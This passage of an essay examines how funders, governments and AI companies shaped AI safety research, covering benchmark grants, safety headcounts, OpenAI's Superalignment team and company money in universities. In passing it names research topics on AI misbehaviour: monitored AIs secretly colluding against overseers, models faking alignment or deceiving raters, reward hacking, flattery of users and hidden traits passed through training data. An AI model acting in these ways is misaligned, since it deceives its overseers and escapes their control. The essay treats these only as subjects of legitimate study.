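Berger and Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over the excluded subjects. Some did so for digital minds after about a year. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund jointly invited applications for research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Longview, which advises wealthy donors and makes its own grants, had been one of the Future Fund's largest grantees, receiving $15 million. The Navigation Fund gets its money from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Habryka had named as a donor attracted by the movement's stranger ideas. This fits Habryka's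 argument, though a few donors' choices can't establish it.

The lost funding could be replaced because the field was so small. Moskovitz had said that digital minds research did not need much money at that stage and that he hoped someone else would pay for it. A year's delay can still matter in a new field, because students choose their subjects and researchers accept other jobs in the meantime.

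In October 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding digital minds research, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and some research on humanity's future. He did not consider this a major change, since Open Philanthropy was already working with more donors. But for about sixteen months before that, researchers had needed another funder for subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to support.

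Efforts to recruit other donors had been hard to sustain. Habryka had worked for years on Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help additional donors give money. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had discouraged it. He also said that he largely stopped working on Lightspeed after Lightcone lost its funding. Critics thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for programs that distributed his own money, and Habryka agreed that the refusal was not unreasonable. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged the effort, because he too wanted more donors.

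The amount a donor withdraws is a poor guide to the effect on a particular subject. FTX's collapse removed tens of millions of dollars from AI safety, but much of the established research had other donors. The subjects Good Ventures excluded made up a small part of its budget, but excluding a subject could remove most of its available funding if few other donors would consider it. Good Ventures had the most influence over research that had no commercial use and no other donor.

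## How evaluations became the best-funded problem, 2023 to 2025

While Good Ventures stopped funding some small subjects, Open Philanthropy was putting more of its technical AI safety money into evaluations. They received between half and two-thirds of that money in 2024, mostly for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Several governments began paying for AI tests at about the same time. Companies were also releasing much stronger models, and policymakers wanted to know what those models could do, so the funders may have been responding to the same events as everyone else.

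### Counting the 2024 grants

The best-known figures come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post based on a few hours' review of Open Philanthropy's grants database. The author took the grants listed under risks from advanced AI, removed those for policy, and sorted the rest by topic, mostly by reading their names. Technical grants for the year came to $28 million. Evaluations and benchmarks got 68 percent, or about $19 million, and all other topics shared the remaining $9 million.

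Those other topics had received $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. The author projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, 83 percent less than in 2022. The projection apparently scaled up the first ten months to a full year, but the database was out of date. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the foundation had approved some grants it had not yet posted, so the 2024 figure was too low to compare directly with earlier years.

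The following March, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put the year's technical commitments at roughly $50 million, including about $25 million for benchmarks. Late grants and slow posting probably explain much of the $22 million gap between that figure and the database total. The database also generally leaves out money that other donors gave on Open Philanthropy's advice, but this is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of what the foundation raised or directed across all its causes, and 15 percent of $50 million is only $7.5 million.

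The shift looks less extreme in Berger's figures, which put the share for evaluations at about half and leave about $25 million for everything else. That is 60 percent below the 2022 figure instead of 83 percent. 2022 was also an unusual year, because up to $14.5 million of its total came from awards for deep learning work that Open Philanthropy announced that April and did not plan to renew.

Coefficient Giving later published two totals for 2024 that use other definitions. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for technical safety, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building combined. Some of the $168 million paid for training programs whose graduates went into interpretability and other subjects, so technical grants alone understate the foundation's support for those subjects.

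### The benchmark request of 2023

Most of the evaluation money came through a single request for proposals. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to build benchmarks for agents based on large language models, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Some experts expected these agents to outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others expected them to run into basic limits. Existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement because most consisted of self-contained questions, and many of the rest used games or simple web searches. Even a perfect score would not have shown how close an agent was to doing a difficult job.

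Open Philanthropy wanted the new benchmarks to have three properties:

- High construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. The foundation therefore preferred tasks from real professions.
- Consequential tasks. The hardest ones should take a human expert at least a few hours, and success should imply large economic effects or serious risks.
- A continuous scale. Scores should rise gradually as models improve, for instance through partial credit, so that people get some warning before an agent can do the whole task.

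To get these, the foundation would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, had only ten or twenty tasks, or needed people to grade the results. It expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per project. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group* (2024) records one of the grants, $1,052,500 for tests of whether agents could speed up AI research.

The request excluded tests of a model's alignment, values, ethics or fairness, and tests of whether users could trick it into carrying out harmful instructions. The money was therefore for tests of what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. High scores on these tests would not show whether a model would use its abilities against its users.

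Open Philanthropy hoped that better measurements would give policymakers a scientific consensus on which to base safety rules. Its request for proposals closed in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. A companion request on forecasting AI's effects had closed that May after awarding $2 million, according to the foundation's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*.

### Objections to paying for better tests

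A good benchmark can also help companies build more powerful AI, by attracting investors and showing developers which changes work. Ajeya Cotra, who led the request for proposals, expected it to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer but thought the benefits were greater. She asked 47 experienced people in the field whether they agreed (Cotra 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*). She wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people could take a risky action and the person who most overestimates its value goes ahead.

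Thirty people answered. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Most funders would not consult this many people, but some respondents were not independent of the foundation. Those who agreed to be named included Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, who both worked there, and Christiano, who was married to Cotra. Because of the marriage, the testing team at Christiano's organization could not apply, even though the request listed the team's tasks among the examples to follow. The team later became METR, a separate nonprofit.

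Soares worried that tests would give people a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do when they revealed a dangerous ability. *Brief analysis* raised a similar objection, that evaluations might show exactly when frightening systems arrive without stopping anyone from building them. The Open Philanthropy employee answered that clear results could persuade people to adopt safeguards that cost time and money. The value of a test therefore depends on whether a company or government acts on the results. By early 2025, Berger reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments were using some of the benchmarks to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. That is evidence of demand for the tests, but it doesn't show how much the results changed anyone's decisions.

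*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticizes at least two grants for going to professors who were developing agents. One of them, Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, led a $1,045,620 project to test agents on software engineering. People who build agents are likely to know how to test them, so this alone doesn't make it a bad grant. But it fits the pattern Myers found in medicine, where targeted money mostly attracts researchers who already work close to the topic.

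### Too few grantmakers

Open Philanthropy's funding for other topics may have fallen because of a shortage of staff and projects rather than a loss of interest. When a critic guessed online that it had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety, Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a larger team, agreed that a lack of staff had held back technical grants too much. He added that the foundation had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

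A foundation with a very small staff and one large request for proposals open will mostly fund the subject of that request. Adding a grantmaker interested in interpretability could have lowered the evaluation share without cutting any funding for benchmarks. The 2024 percentages therefore reflect how the foundation used its staff's time as much as what it thought of each topic.

Berger attributed the low spending to difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The disappointment was a judgment about research, but Berger thought it had become outdated as AI progress made technical work more useful. He wrote that the foundation had been slow to recognize this change and, in retrospect, should have expanded its support sooner.

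### The $40 million request of 2025

In early 2025, the new team at Open Philanthropy tried to catch up by issuing *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites, and set a high bar for proposals in three others.

| Group | Areas | Favorites | High bar | Example |
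|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether monitored AIs could secretly cooperate against their overseers |
| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to be aligned |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a network's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating how often a model will do something very rare |
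| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ideas for aligning AI far smarter than people |

Many of these projects would be evaluations in the broad sense, but they test what models tend to do, which the 2023 request had excluded. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* describes a separate call for capability tests, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Governance also had its own program, but agent foundations had no entry. A theorist could apply to study why trained networks generalize as they do, or could propose a new approach to superintelligence, which would have to meet the high bar.

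The foundation gave two reasons for its choices. First, companies might soon use agents with roughly human abilities in important jobs and would need ways to control them. Second, methods that work on those agents might fail on more capable systems, which could, for example, deceive the people rating them. Most of the favorites were experiments on existing language models, although the second reason seems to favor basic theory and the request did call for a more principled understanding of AI.

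Open Philanthropy also admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". This is unusually direct evidence that a funder's limitations affected which topics it asked for. Open Philanthropy presented the list as its current priorities rather than an objective ranking of the field's problems, and was willing to fund some work outside it. A funder can hardly judge research that nobody on its staff understands, but the bias puts applicants in unfamiliar subjects at a disadvantage.

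Coefficient Giving says the request helped technical giving more than triple in a year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. The foundation did not break down that total by topic, but even if half had gone to evaluations, other topics would have received about $78 million, more than in 2022. The extreme concentration on benchmarks therefore probably lasted only about a year.

### Government money and the demand for tests

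Governments had a practical reason to want evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for serious risks, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds. These thresholds are useful only if evaluations can show when a model has crossed them. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen argue that evaluations are also needed because AI companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do before they build it. Without tests, millions of people might have access to a model before anyone discovers that it can help design a biological weapon.

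A dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, which its creator published online in July 2026, lists about $339 million from government programs. These are the main entries:

| Program | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---:|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute and the taskforce before it | $125 million | Program budget (£100 million) |
| UK Alignment Project | about $34 million | Research funding program |
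| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | Program budget (£59 million) |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | Budget over five years |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | Research funding program |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million | Budget over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Funding for 2024 |
| DARPA, for robustness to attacks | $10 million | Funding for fiscal year 2024 |
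| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | Stated funding (€9.08 million) |

The budgets of the UK institute, ARIA, Canada and Australia make up about three-quarters of the total. These are spending plans, often covering several years, that governments can change. Canada's budget is only about $7 million a year and Australia's about $5 million. The UK institute's annual budget is much larger, at around £50 million, or $62 million at the dataset's exchange rate. That is more than Open Philanthropy committed to all technical safety research in 2024, though it also has to cover the institute's staff and operations.

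Much of this money funded work other than tests. ARIA sought mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe, and the Alignment Project funds alignment research. Some of the money also came from private sources. The dataset shows a $5 million overlap between the National Science Foundation's program and Open Philanthropy's giving, and another overlap between the Alignment Project and money from OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. Adding every program to the philanthropic total would therefore count some dollars twice.

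### The claim that interpretability ran 37 times ahead

The dataset's most striking result is that scientific attention to interpretability was about 37 times what its grants would predict. Its creator calculated this as:

papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar × grants for the topic)

A ratio of 1 means that a topic has as many papers as its grants would predict at the average rate for all topics in the dataset with both grants and a paper count. Interpretability had $1.04 million in itemized grants. A keyword search found 1,223 papers on it, with 34 in 2020, 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. If those were the only papers, a ratio of 37 would mean that the average rate predicts about 33 papers for $1.04 million in grants.

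The grant figure for interpretability is almost certainly much too low. The dataset contains only 79 itemized grants, while Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical grants in 2025 alone. Six of the 24 recipients of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards were funded for interpretability. If those six received average amounts, they got about $3.6 million in total, more than three times what the dataset lists for interpretability across all funders and years. Using that amount instead would cut the ratio from 37 to about 11.

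Company spending is a bigger omission, because companies such as Anthropic employ their own interpretability teams. The dataset also separates investments from grants, which is sensible because investors expect a return. But Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $50 million, and including that investment alone would bring the ratio below 1. The 37-fold gap is therefore between papers and recorded grants, and it does not show that interpretability researchers were short of money.

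The average is also flawed because it includes Canadian and Australian institute budgets, which pay for many things besides papers. This lowers the formula's expected number of papers per dollar. Keyword counts are also sensitive to the choice of words. An earlier search that included the bare word "interpretability" found several times as many papers, because the term is common throughout machine learning. The dataset's creator warns that the shape of each curve is more reliable than its exact numbers.

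The evaluation figures are just as uncertain. The dataset lists $96.7 million for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, but includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which says it spent about $25 million on benchmarks. The dataset also counts the Canadian, Australian and EU institutions' money as evaluation funding, but classifies most of the money for the British institute, a major tester of AI models, as field-building. Adding the missing benchmark money and the £100 million British budget would raise the total to about $245 million. Adding only the benchmark money and leaving out the Canadian, Australian and EU institutions would reduce the total to about $54 million.

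Evaluations were clearly the largest topic in Open Philanthropy's technical program in 2024. Whether they were the best-funded problem in the whole field depends on these choices and on how much companies spent on everything else.

### Whether money or papers came first

Whether papers or funding came first differs by topic, as far as these records can establish. In interpretability, the growth in papers began before the April 2022 awards and continued while Open Philanthropy's spending outside evaluations fell. Learning from human feedback is an even clearer case of papers coming first, because they multiplied without any itemized grants in the dataset.

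The dataset counts grants from 2021 as AI control funding, so money seems to have come before the research agenda, which Redwood Research published only in 2023. Those grants were general support for a new organization, and they count as control funding only because of what Redwood did later. They show that flexible money can lead to a new topic, but not that the funder had picked control in advance.

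Governance funding also outpaced papers, rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023 by the dataset's count. The dataset has no governance figure for 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so actual funding was much less steady than these figures suggest. A search of technical preprints also misses most of the reports governance researchers write and the advice they give officials. Similarly, agent foundations grants appear to exceed papers partly because the term rarely appears in the search before 2024, although the research is much older.

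Funding for evaluations came soon after the early work. METR's predecessor started in 2022 and tested GPT-4 before its release. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes in 2023, and Open Philanthropy opened its request for benchmark proposals that November, the same month as the first international AI safety summit. The large grants came in 2024.

### Policy demand, stronger models and the funder's choice

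This order only weakly supports the idea that Open Philanthropy created the demand for evaluations. Its 2023 request listed six existing sets of tests as examples of what the funder wanted, so the work had already begun. The money could still have made the new benchmarks larger and more realistic, because few academics could otherwise afford tasks that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each to run.

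In 2021 the foundation had also asked for ways to measure risks from AI, but only two of the 24 recipients on its first list worked on this. Two years later, a request for measurements attracted $25 million worth of projects that it wanted to fund. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, and there was more for a test to find. The two requests are not fully comparable, because the first emphasized failures such as reward hacking, offered smaller grants and had to divide its money among several topics.

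Governments are another comparison, since most of their money did not come from Open Philanthropy. Britain, Canada, the United States and the EU all began paying for testing within about two years of ChatGPT's release, which suggests a common cause. Australia followed in 2025. But the foundation still had some influence on these governments. Coefficient Giving reports that graduates of MATS, a research training program it has funded since 2019, make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some government institutes. Another grantee's engineers were designing tests for the British institute. Governments probably wanted tests because models were getting stronger and the public was alarmed, and philanthropic money helped supply people who could build them.

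Open Philanthropy had its own interest in the results. In the email that accompanied the survey, Cotra listed "convincing people of short timelines (if that's true)" among the benefits, as well as being able to tie precautions to a model's abilities. A funder that wants to persuade people has a reason to prefer dramatic tests. In its request, the foundation partly guarded against this by asking for benchmarks on which poor scores should reassure worried experts and good scores should worry skeptics. A funder with no opinion about timelines could also have seen that the existing tests were inadequate, so the interest test can't separate the foundation's wish to persuade from the evidence that better tests were needed.

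The benchmarks look mostly like coordination. They filled a gap that people on both sides of the argument recognized and gave companies and governments shared tools, much as DARPA's challenges gave robotics teams a common course. The drop in support for other topics is harder to defend. No discovery in 2023 or 2024 had made interpretability or oversight less important, and Berger wrote that AI progress in this period was making technical safety research more useful. The foundation's staff shortage and its outdated disappointment with earlier grants explain the drop better. Interpretability could keep growing on company money, but a subject with no commercial sponsor had to wait for the foundation to hire more people.

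## AI companies as sponsors of safety research

Managers at an AI company can change what its safety researchers study by moving them to another project, without issuing a call for proposals or waiting for a grant to end. The leading companies also own the strongest models and much of the computing power needed to study them, so even researchers who work elsewhere may need their help.

Companies gained this position partly by hiring from universities. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics center at the University of Chicago, traces the shift to Geoffrey Hinton, a professor who sold a startup from his academic lab to Google and moved there with two graduate students. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI.

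Employees have some power too. Demand for leading AI researchers far exceeds supply, according to Fortune (2025), so someone who dislikes their employer's priorities may be able to join a competitor, much as postwar physicists could turn to another military service. But Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses that keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Others stay and push for changes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers want more say on safety, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy.

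### How many people companies employ on safety

The most recent count comes from a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), which compared investment in safety jobs to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

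It is unclear which jobs count as safety jobs in these figures. An online tally from September 2025, limited to technical research, found far fewer: 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of about 620 in the field. Its author estimated some of these numbers from published research and said they might be too low.

By that tally, the three companies employed 14 percent of technical safety researchers. Replacing its company figures with Olson's count of 373 people raises the share to about 41 percent. That higher share may be an overestimate because some of the 373 may not do research. Both shares may be too high if the tally missed many academics, as some of its readers argued.

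Spending is harder to estimate, because companies generally don't report safety research separately from other research. If each of the 373 people cost $500,000 a year in pay and overhead, the total would be about $187 million, somewhat more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025. This total is only illustrative and excludes computing power, which could cost more than the staff.

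### Safety topics and commercial incentives

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that appeared between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes a paper if a company published it on its website or employed its first author, and if the paper could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It sorts the papers by topic and considers whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

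| Topic | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---:|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | May lead to better models and attract technical staff |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows companies to sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and reassure customers |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since limits could make AI agents less useful |
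| Honesty | 3 | Would make models more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak in the near term |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents embarrassing leaks |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Weak, since results could alarm the public |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Mixed, since agents must cooperate but blame for failures is unclear |
| AI control | 0 | Weak, unless it allows the use of untrusted models |

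The four topics with the most papers all have fairly clear commercial uses. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations, has little commercial use and only two papers. This fits the idea that companies choose safety research that also helps their business.

But the incentives don't fully explain which topics companies study. Honest models would be extremely valuable to companies, yet only three papers were about honesty. Interpretability had 19, although its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its popularity may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of those papers. They relied on their own judgment of the incentives, without a numerical scale, so another analyst might have found a weaker match between incentives and research.

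Unpublished work could change these findings as well. A company has good reason to keep robustness research secret, because publishing a defense can help attackers get around it. The search also missed several DeepMind papers on interactions between AI systems, some because their first authors worked elsewhere.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on deliberately misaligned test models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They suggested that progress in these areas might be slow without money from governments, donors or universities. The prediction about misaligned models now looks doubtful for Anthropic, which has continued to build them and has released some for others to study. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach.

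By contrast, Redwood Research developed the idea of AI control mainly with philanthropic money, while the three companies had no papers on it and little reason to do the early research. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up AI control if outsiders showed it was promising, and Anthropic has since published work on testing control methods.

### Research before and after release

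In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked whether companies neglect what happens once people start using their products. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to classify the papers and found 1,178 on safety and reliability.

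Many papers had authors from several institutions, so credit was split in proportion to authorship, and a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and universities produced 3,578. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so companies did not neglect safety as a whole.

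The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on bias had become less common at companies and now came mainly from universities. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers, where AI already in use could harm people.

The same figure for universities was 6 percent, so they were not doing much more. Dividing the study's counts by each group's total output shows that the gap also varies by subject:

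| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 4 | 4 |
| False answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

Relative to their total output, companies published twice as much as universities on false answers and coding errors, which drive customers away. They published about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. This pattern fits commercial interest better than a general neglect of deployed AI. The numbers are small, though, and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which counted phishing and spam as misinformation.

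The study also measured influence by citations, which averaged 78 for company papers and 22 for university papers. The true gap is probably wider, because the database was missing an OpenAI paper on human feedback with about 13,000 citations. A company's choice of topics can therefore affect researchers it doesn't pay, though researchers also cite work because they find it useful.

Strauss and colleagues blame the focus on unreleased models partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. The field's main donors shared that philosophy, so their money and the companies' money favored some of the same work. Testing a model before release also makes sense if the worst accidents might happen soon afterward. The neglect of medicine or copyright does not distort AI safety research in the narrow sense, but the neglect of persuasion might,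 because a system could escape human control by manipulating people.

Strauss and colleagues are most critical of how little data outside researchers can get. Companies can see how people use their models and when the models fail, while outsiders mostly rely on press reports and a few old collections of conversations. The companies are therefore best able to study harm, but they also have the least reason to publish what they find. The study proposes giving approved researchers limited access to company records, with legal protection for the companies.

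### Human feedback becomes product engineering

Learning from human feedback began as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Jan Leike, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Writing a formula for a good backflip is hard, but people could watch two short clips and choose the better one.

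Training a chatbot this way takes several steps. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), a common formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead means people should choose A about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

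OpenAI used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and in 2022 to train ChatGPT. Before training on human feedback, a language model continues text in any plausible way, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Afterward, it is much more likely to answer. The commercial value was obvious, and the specialized safety method became a standard part of building chatbots.

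Safety research on human feedback came about five years before the successful chatbot, so commercial demand did not create the idea. That demand explains much of the later growth, to almost 1,800 papers in 2025. Open Philanthropy was also funding this work in 2022, but the seven grants on its first list were too few to account for the increase.

Companies also tested the method on a scale no donor could have paid for, and this revealed one of its main weaknesses. The training rewards answers that people like, even wrong ones. Chatbots often claim to share their users' opinions, and they repeat common misconceptions more readily to people who seem less educated.

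Judging work that people can't understand is harder. Besides debates between AI systems, researchers have proposed having a person do a task with the help of many copies of a trusted AI, training a more capable AI to imitate the whole team, and repeating the process. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor simpler methods they could use immediately. The count of 31 papers on human feedback may therefore overstate how much attention companies gave to supervising AI more capable than people.

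Critics argue that the method also sped up AI development by making chatbots profitable. Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would probably have found other ways to make their models useful, and that researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study its harder successors. This is plausible, but the successors may still have received too little attention once the simple method was making money.

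### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work on that harder problem. Sutskever and Leike led the team, which aimed to learn within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over those four years.

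The words "so far" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of its 2023 computing power. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after four. It was still far more than most safety researchers had.

In one experiment, the team used a weak model to train a stronger one, imitating a future in which people supervise AI more capable than themselves. The strong model did better than the weak one, but not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. The team also studied interpretability, and Delaney and colleagues credit it with using GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in an older model.

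In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never provided close to the promised amount. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across the company.

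The dissolution may have had other causes. Six months earlier, Sutskever had joined other board members in removing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever would probably have found it hard to stay whatever happened to the computing budget, and a team that loses both leaders may not survive.

The shortage of computing power is better evidence of commercial influence, because it apparently began before the leaders left. OpenAI had announced no discovery that made the problem easier or less important, but it had a popular product that needed the same chips. Without internal records, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much computing power the team received, but the interest test points to the company's commercial needs as the cause of the shortage.

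Leike joined Anthropic, where he said he would continue working on AI-assisted safety research. The research agenda therefore continued after it lost its sponsor. A less famous researcher, or one with a less commercially attractive specialty, might not have found another company willing to fund the work.

### Company money for outside researchers

Companies also fund researchers they don't employ. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million in grants for work on the kinds of problems OpenAI's Superalignment team was studying. These included $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. The program could spread the team's agenda to universities, including students who had not yet chosen a specialty.

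Anthropic announced its own fellowship a year later. It offered the first fellows $2,100 a week for six months and about $10,000 a month for computing, with Anthropic researchers as mentors. Such a program trains newcomers and lets the company try out possible employees. Its research can still cover subjects that are embarrassing for AI companies. In one project, researchers found that a model can pass hidden traits to another through training data that seems unrelated to them, which is awkward for companies that train new models on the output of old ones.

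The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, created its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt. The fund was meant for independent researchers and initially focused on tests for dangerous abilities. Even if the companies had supplied all $10 million, that would be only about 5 percent of the illustrative $187 million annual cost of their safety staff.

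In 2026 OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million then available. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the project and chooses the research, so OpenAI has less control over who receives its money than it would in a fellowship where its own staff chose the fellows. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has a separate and much larger budget.

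Access to models can matter as much as money. A company may offer researchers free use of a chatbot, but they usually can't inspect the network behind it or the records of how other people use it. For many studies, researchers can instead inspect a freely downloadable model. Delaney and colleagues point out that universities can improve interpretability methods without a company's permission, because these methods don't need the largest models. But researchers can't use a downloadable model to check how often a company's own product misleads its customers.

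### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, gives the most critical account of company money in universities. It examines computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding the Abdallas could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received money from a large technology company at some point. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had.

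They couldn't determine the funding of another 16 ethics researchers. The share would be 39 percent if none of those had taken company money and 71 percent if all had. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is also 58 percent. This weakens the charge that companies were targeting ethics, since they seem to have funded AI researchers in general, including some who wrote about ethics.

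*The Grey Hoodie Project* argues that money can change which questions researchers ask even when nobody intends it to. It doesn't claim that technology companies are deliberately manipulating academics. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, but no comparable collection exists for AI. The paper also reports that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers, which is direct evidence of pressure inside a company.

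*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. They admit that they chose tobacco partly because people dislike it. They also concede that technology companies have probably done more good than harm, and that the damage from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from smoking. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams (2021), in the interview *The paper has been very divisive*, that some researchers had welcomed the comparison, but academics at one conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

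Another common objection, Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute, is that researchers know who pays them, can allow for it, and sometimes criticize their funders. He replied that studies in other fields show that funding biases research even when scientists disclose their funding. He also pointed out that Google had dismissed a critical report partly because its rival Oracle had funded the group behind it. He argued that if Google thinks Oracle's money makes research suspect, people should be just as careful about research that Google pays for.

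That is a fair reply to Google, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. In research on ocean noise, the Navy's own laboratories showed most of the bias, while outside scientists funded by the Navy got results similar to those of scientists whose sponsors had no stake in the findings. By analogy, company employees would deserve more suspicion than university grantees, though neither group's results would show which questions the researchers had learned not to ask.

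The comparison with tobacco also fits AI safety less well than AI ethics. Tobacco companies funded research on other subjects to draw attention away from the harm their product caused, whereas leading AI companies publicly warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and pay people to study how. Their neglect of misinformation research looks more like the tobacco case, but the data can't show whether they avoided the subject or found it less useful.

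Abdalla suggested a central body to manage industry money for universities, but he doubted it would happen because he expected the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry to resist it. The Alignment Project resembles his proposal in one respect, because the company that gives the money does not pick the recipients.

### Donors' ties to Anthropic

Some of the field's independent donors also have financial interests in AI companies, especially Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and FTX also invested. Moskovitz has since moved a stake reportedly worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. This reduces his personal interest in the company, but the causes he supports would still have more money if Anthropic succeeded.

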